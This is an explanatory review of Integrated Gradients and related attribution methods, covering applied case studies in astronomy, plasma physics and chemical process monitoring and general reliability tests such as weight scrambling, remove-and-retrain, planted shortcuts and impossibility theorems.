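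### Radio bursts that repeat

Fast radio bursts are flashes of radio waves that last about a thousandth of a second and mostly come from outside our galaxy. Some sources flash repeatedly, while astronomers have seen others only once. In *Repeating versus Nonrepeating Fast Radio Bursts*, Kharel, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier, ConvNeXt, to tell the two kinds apart from the shape of a single burst. Their data, from CHIME, a radio telescope in Canada, contained 3,564 one-off bursts and 981 bursts from 83 repeating sources. Each image shows a burst's brightness by time and radio frequency.

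The network correctly classified 85% of the test bursts, half of which were repeaters. The researchers applied IG to one correctly classified repeater, with a black image as the baseline. The burst received the highest scores, which they took as a sign that the network was relying on the right part of the image.

This check is weak. It rules out a network that ignored the burst in that image and relied on noise, but the burst is the brightest part of the picture, and a black baseline tends to give bright pixels larger attributions. The heatmap would probably look similar whether the network used the burst's duration or its range of frequencies.

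Kharel and colleagues therefore used a method other than IG to find out which properties mattered. They trained a second network on clean, computer-generated copies of the bursts, then gave it artificial bursts in which they varied two properties at a time. The network tended to classify long bursts with a narrow range of frequencies as repeaters, which agrees with earlier statistical studies. It also tended to classify bursts with three evenly spaced parts as non-repeaters, though the researchers describe this pattern as tentative.

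The training and test sets also contained different bursts from the same repeating sources, so the network could have learned to recognise the sources instead of a general difference between the two kinds. The researchers argue against this because bursts from the three most active sources did not form separate groups when they compared the bursts' shapes. Keeping all the bursts from some sources for testing would test this more directly.

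Later observations showed that six bursts listed as one-offs in an earlier catalogue came from repeating sources, which allowed a small test of the classifier. It had not been trained on these six, and it classified four of them as repeaters.

### How far to measure an electric field

In *An Interpretable Operator-Learning Model for Electric Field Profile Reconstruction in Discharges*, Yang, Sugeng and colleagues (2025) used attributions to plan an experiment. They measure electric fields in plasma, an electrically charged gas, by sending a focused laser beam through it. The field doubles the frequency of some of the light. The strength of this signal depends on the field along the whole beam, so one reading does not give the field at any single point. They therefore move the plasma along the beam, record the signal at many positions and use a network to reconstruct the field.

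Each extra position takes time, and the signal far from the centre is weak. To find out how far the measurements need to extend, Yang and colleagues used IG on 5,000 simulated signals, with a signal of zero as the baseline:

1. They located the outermost point at which the attributions changed sharply.
2. They divided its distance from the centre by the signal's half-width, the distance at which the signal falls to half its peak.
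3. They compared the results across all the signals and chose a limit of 4.2 half-widths on each side.

For a signal with a half-width of 3 mm, this means measuring 12.6 mm in each direction.

The researchers tested the limit by setting the signal outside it to zero. The network still reconstructed the field well in four chosen examples, and its error on simulated discharges was nearly the same as with the full signal. It also worked on real measurements, in one case with only eight positions.

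Nobody knew the true field for the real discharge, so the researchers put the reconstructed field into the physical equation for the laser signal and compared the result with the measured signal. The two agreed closely. This is a strong check on the network because it uses known physics and doesn't depend on the attributions. It would miss an error only if two different fields could produce the same signal, which Yang and colleagues consider unlikely but can't rule out.

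The evidence that IG was needed to find the limit is weaker. Many bell-shaped signals have almost vanished at 4.2 half-widths. A Gaussian curve has fallen to about 0.0005% of its peak, so setting the rest to zero changes almost nothing. A Lorentzian curve, which has heavier tails, is still at about 5%. Measuring until the signal disappears into the noise might work just as well. The researchers also trained the network partly on incomplete signals, which would have made it more tolerant of missing data.

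The test also doesn't show that 4.2 is the smallest safe limit. Yang and colleagues call it conservative and say that narrower measurements are sometimes enough. But for signals with a single peak, they had to go out to 4.8 half-widths to include 99% of the points they had located. Plotting the error for a range of limits would show where the reconstruction begins to fail. Yang and colleagues also caution that the 4.2 limit is probably specific to their network, which works only for symmetrical fields.

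### Finding the fault in a chemical plant

In a chemical plant, a fault in one place quickly affects many instruments. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) asked whether attributions could point operators to the part of the plant where a fault began. They used the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated plant and long-standing engineering benchmark. The simulator introduces each fault, so nearly all the causes are known.

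An LSTM identified the type of fault from 41 measurements and 12 control settings. The researchers compared IG with another attribution method, SHAP, and averaged the scores over the first 100 samples after each fault.

The two methods usually agreed. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water varied, both gave their highest scores to the reactor temperature and the cooling valve setting. When the supply of one ingredient failed, both marked the control for its feed valve. Control settings can be better evidence than measurements because the control system compensates for faults. If it opens the cooling valve far enough to keep the reactor at the right temperature, the problem shows up mainly in the valve setting.

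The methods differed for four of the faults. In one, the composition of an incoming stream varied at random. IG highlighted the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, while SHAP highlighted the work done by a compressor and the temperature of the separator's cooling water. Gravanis and colleagues think SHAP was more informative, because the variables it highlighted departed further from their normal values and the largest departures should occur near the cause.

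That argument is uncertain because the fault was in the feed, yet neither method gave high scores to the instruments that measure the composition of the gas entering the reactor. A large departure also shows only that a variable changed, not that the network used it. One could test which method described the network better by replacing the readings each ranked highest with normal ones and checking whether the network still recognised the fault.

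Once the classifier identifies a fault, such as a change in the reactor's cooling water, an operator already knows where to look, so the attributions are of limited use. They would help more with a fault that has no known cause. The benchmark includes one, and it is among the four faults on which IG and SHAP disagreed. A more realistic trial would train a network only to separate normal from abnormal operation, then introduce faults it had never seen and count how often the highest attribution scores fell in the right part of the plant.

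## How far can the scores be trusted in general?

Most of the checks described so far each cover one model and one dataset. Other researchers have tested attribution methods more generally by scrambling a network's weights, deleting the highest-scoring pixels, or planting a shortcut and checking whether the heatmap shows it. IG did badly on several of these tests, though some have serious flaws. A theorem also limits what can be inferred from the scores. Overall, the results support using IG to follow up a specific suspicion about a model, but not to declare a model free of faults.

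### Scrambling the network

A heatmap that explains a network should change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. They used Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing.

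For IG, the effect of scrambling the weights in Inception v3 depended on whether the scores kept their signs. Without signs, the heatmap still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks were scrambled, and the ranking of the pixels stayed similar. With signs, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled.

An invented image of four pixels, with a black baseline, shows how this can happen:

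| Pixel | Brightness | Average slope, trained | IG score, trained | Average slope, scrambled | IG score, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 3 | −2 | −2 |

The two networks have slopes of opposite sign at every pixel, but if the software plots absolute values, both heatmaps show A and B as black, C as dim and D as bright. The resemblance comes from the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the IG formula, which equals the pixel's brightness when the baseline is black.

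Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images, so it does no better than chance on new ones. IG's heatmaps changed, particularly in their signs, but the digits remained clearly visible. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake these heatmaps for legitimate explanations. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, failed them.

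Two of IG's inventors had already answered an earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which used only absolute scores. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) point out that black pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image and score zero for every network when the baseline is black. Because of these shared zeros, the rank correlation would be about 0.98 even if the absolute scores of the remaining 20% were unrelated.

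When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of the absolute scores dropped to about 0.4. Multiplying each image by two sets of random numbers and comparing the results gave almost the same figure, 0.42, so the remaining correlation came from the image, not the network. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. The sum of the scores also approached 0, as completeness requires when a scrambled network no longer favours the original digit. Scaling every heatmap to full brightness hides this change too.

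The two teams therefore agree that signed IG scores respond to scrambling. Sundararajan and Taly say they have not shown the scores to be trustworthy. Passing the test could not show this, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass. But people look at heatmaps rather than signed scores. With a black baseline and absolute values, the bright parts of an image will stand out for almost any network, so a recognisable object in the heatmap is very weak evidence that the network has learned to recognise it.

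The choice of images also affects whether a method passes. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, because their heatmaps marked the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. Pictures of a single digit can't be used to separate methods this way, because a map of what the network uses looks much like a map of the digit's outline.

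### Deleting the highest-scoring pixels

When a perturbation test deletes high-scoring pixels, the output may fall because information was lost. Wang and colleagues point out in their review of gradient methods that it may also fall because the deletion adds noise.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious this problem is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 76.7% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so the damaged images still contained most of the useful information. The original network had failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

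They therefore proposed a test called remove and retrain:

1. Compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels (between 10% and 90% of the total) with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their accuracy on the altered test set.

If an attribution method finds the informative pixels, deleting them should reduce accuracy more than deleting random pixels does. The table shows the accuracy after deleting 90% of the pixels. The Food 101 dataset contains photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap of birds.

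| Method of choosing the pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| IG | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| IG, squared and averaged over noisy copies | 29.4% | 27.8% | 14.9% |

IG, with 25 steps and a black baseline, did worse than random deletion at every deletion level on all three datasets. Plain gradients also did worse than random at the 90% level. Squaring the IG scores and averaging them over 15 noisy copies of each image (last row) did far better than random. IG's scores evidently contain useful information, but ranking the pixels from highest to lowest score uses it poorly.

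Part of the reason is that this ranking leaves pixels with large negative scores in place, even though they can be as informative as those with large positive scores. Squaring the scores, without any noisy copies, made IG slightly better than random. Ignoring the signs therefore helped IG on this test, although it had hidden the effect of scrambling.

Later studies using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, also found that IG did badly. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that IG performed poorly even though it satisfies its axioms.

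### Does retraining test the right network?

The main objection to this test is that it measures the accuracy of new networks, while the attributions describe the original one. Sturmfels and colleagues' network, for example, relied on a corner of each digit image that encoded the answer. If someone deleted that corner and retrained, the new network would probably learn to read the digits and be about as accurate as before. An attribution that correctly highlighted the corner would then score very poorly.

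Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained network is not the one they explained. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the deleted pixels mattered to the original network. If accuracy holds, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contain the same information. They use several levels of deletion because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is deleted. This helps when pixels duplicate each other, but not in the digits example, where the original network did not use the remaining information and the retrained network could.

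Deleting pixels can also help the new network. If the deleted pixels trace a bird's outline, the outline is still visible as a line of uniform colour. This might explain why the edge detector also did worse than random deletion.

The test also favours smooth heatmaps, because they lead it to delete whole patches. IG's speckled heatmaps lead it to delete scattered pixels, which a network can often infer from the many neighbouring pixels that remain. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, smoothing alone made one method's result as good as the best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps in this test and a related one.

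The poor results are therefore good evidence that the pixels with the highest IG scores are not the ones whose removal would most reduce a new network's performance. They are much weaker evidence that IG misdescribed the original network.

### Planting a shortcut

Known-answer tests, like those with invented chemical rules and artificial climate data, avoid this objection because they don't involve retraining the network. Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, ran a similar test with photographs. They added a ball to every picture of a cat but to none of the dogs, then trained EfficientNet and MobileNet networks on the pictures. EfficientNet was 99% accurate on these pictures but 74% on pictures without balls, which confirms that it relied on the ball.

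The study compared four attribution methods, including IG with 64 steps and a black baseline. In networks trained on ordinary pictures, the area around the ball received about 5% to 10% of the total score. In networks trained with the ball, it received up to 30% to 80%, and the increase was significant for every method. The heatmaps gave the ball a large share mainly when the network used it.

Schaaf and colleagues then replaced the highest-scoring regions with random noise, one after another, and averaged the fall in the network's output. For cats and the EfficientNet trained with balls, IG did best, with an average fall of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for layer-wise relevance propagation, 0.12 for Grad-CAM and 0.04 for random regions.

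For pictures of dogs, the same network's output did not fall at all, although most of the highest-scoring pixels were on the dog. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that the network based its decisions almost entirely on the ball. It may have answered "cat" when there was a ball and "dog" otherwise. If so, it answered "dog" because there was no ball, and IG with a black baseline could not mark that absence, just as it could not mark missing nitrogen in a molecule. Someone who saw only the dog heatmaps would probably conclude that the network recognised dogs.

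*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) applies the same idea to text classifiers, where the shortcut is a word or combination of words that gives away the label. It compares different settings of four popular attribution methods and finds that settings dismissed as inferior can do better than the recommended ones. For IG, the settings include the baseline, the number of steps and the method for combining the scores in each word's vector. A developer worried about a particular kind of shortcut could plant one like it, see which settings find it, and use those on the real model.

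### Confirming a suspicion or discovering a fault

Schaaf and colleagues knew where the ball was, so they could measure the score around it and compare it with a clean network's. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in which the user doesn't know what the shortcut is. They planted signals in training data, confirmed that the networks relied on them, and tested three kinds of explanation: attributions, scores for human concepts, and lists of influential training examples.

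The explanations did not help users detect a shortcut they didn't already know about, especially one that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Blur has no single location for a heatmap to highlight, as a ball does. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a network depended on a shortcut when it didn't.

False alarms do more harm in a search for unknown faults. Suppose that heatmaps look suspicious for 80% of networks with a shortcut and for 30% of networks without one. These invented figures give the following results for 100 networks:

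| | No particular suspicion | Good reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with a shortcut | 10 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 8 | 40 |
| False alarms | 27 | 15 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 23% | 73% |

The heatmaps are equally good in both columns, but an alarm is much more credible when there was already a reason to suspect the network. DeGrave and colleagues had such a reason in the chest X-ray study, because they knew the images with and without COVID-19 came from different sources.

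*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. It evaluates them by comparing explanations from networks with and without the shortcut. A measurable difference would show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut. But a developer usually has no network without the shortcut to compare against, and so could still miss the difference.

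### What does the theorem rule out?

A positive score is unreliable evidence that raising the feature would raise the output, although people often read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every attribution method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP.

Two invented models that predict the benefit of a drug from its dose show the problem. The patient takes a dose of 2, and the baseline is 0:

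- Model A: benefit = 0.5 × dose
- Model B: benefit = 2 × ReLU(dose) − 3 × ReLU(dose − 1)

| | Dose 0 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 2.1 | Score at dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Dose is the only feature, so any complete method must give it the whole difference of 1 in both models. That score correctly describes the benefit compared with taking no drug, but it doesn't show that a slightly higher dose helps in Model A and harms in Model B. The slope at the input does show this, since it is 0.5 in Model A and −1 in Model B.

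A score of zero can also mislead. At a dose of 3, Model B predicts a benefit of 0, so the score is 0. But raising the dose by 0.1 still lowers the predicted benefit by 0.1.

The theorem extends this to inputs with many features. For any input, any feature, and any two ways the output might respond to changes in that feature within some range, there are networks that respond in the first way and networks that respond in the second, all with the same score for that feature. So no rule for interpreting the score can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

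The result depends on three conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The possible networks are flexible enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the input with a variety of simple behaviours elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size are.
- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

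The proof works because completeness ties the scores to the output at the baseline. Networks that behave identically near the input can behave very differently far from it, and the scores will reflect that distant behaviour.

### Are trained networks that awkward?

The theorem covers every network that could exist, but training may rarely produce the ones on which the scores fail. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not rule this out, so they ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then tested whether the scores could predict if raising the feature would raise the output and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

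IG (with 20 steps) and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The tabular results matter more in practice, since a loan applicant may well want to know whether raising one number would help. Each image feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know what happens when one pixel gets slightly brighter.

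Many users of IG want it to predict the effect of small changes, though a defender can fairly reply that it was never meant to. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example involving SHAP, in which Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021) took scores near zero to mean that certain entry criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

The table shows what the scores can establish if the user knows nothing else about the network:

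| Question | Can IG scores answer it? |
|---|---|
| How far is the output from the baseline's output? | Yes, from their sum |
| Would a slightly higher value of this feature raise the output? | No |
| Does the network ignore this feature near this input? | No, even if the score is zero |
| Which features might be worth testing? | They can suggest some, but may miss others |

In special cases, the scores can be used to learn more. For example, in a linear model, dividing a feature's score by the difference between its value and the baseline gives the slope, which can be used to calculate the effect of any change to that feature.

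The simplest way to answer the two questions in the middle is to change the feature and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when the output's maximum slope is known. Suppose the slope never exceeds 1 and the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect a feature that can do this about 92% of the time, and would never flag a feature that has no effect.

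The same approach needs roughly 20,000 runs for ten features that may act together. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody can test every combination of pixels in a photograph. Researchers can use attributions to choose which features to test, as many in earlier sections did. The tests can then confirm that a high-scoring feature matters, but they can't show that the untested low-scoring features don't matter.

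### Do these results apply to large language models?

The scrambling and deletion tests used image classifiers that are now old. Repeating remove and retrain on a large language model would be impractical, because Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks for it, five on each of 540 altered datasets. Planting a shortcut is much more feasible, because a researcher can add it while fine-tuning an existing model.

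The theorem also applies to newer networks, since more flexible models satisfy its conditions more easily. Bilodeau and colleagues proved it for continuous features, such as the numbers in an embedding. They say a similar proof would work for discrete features with more than a few possible values.

The 2025 tests on language models gave mixed results, partly because they measured different things. IG did worse than deleting words in the study of hate speech, but methods based on it were among the best on the circuit benchmark.

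Researchers still test some newer variants mainly on images. In their 2026 study of Spectral IG, Kim and colleagues combined perturbation tests, retraining, comparisons with object locations, and a check for information leaking through the deletions.

The amount of compute IG needs on a language model depends on what the user wants to explain. With 50 steps, one set of scores takes 50 gradient computations, however long the prompt is. Deleting each word of a 1,000-word prompt in turn takes 1,000 runs of the model, so IG needs much less compute to explain a single output. But if the user wants separate scores for each of 200 words in an answer, IG takes 10,000 gradient computations. Deletion still takes only 1,000 runs, because each run gives the probability of every word in the answer.
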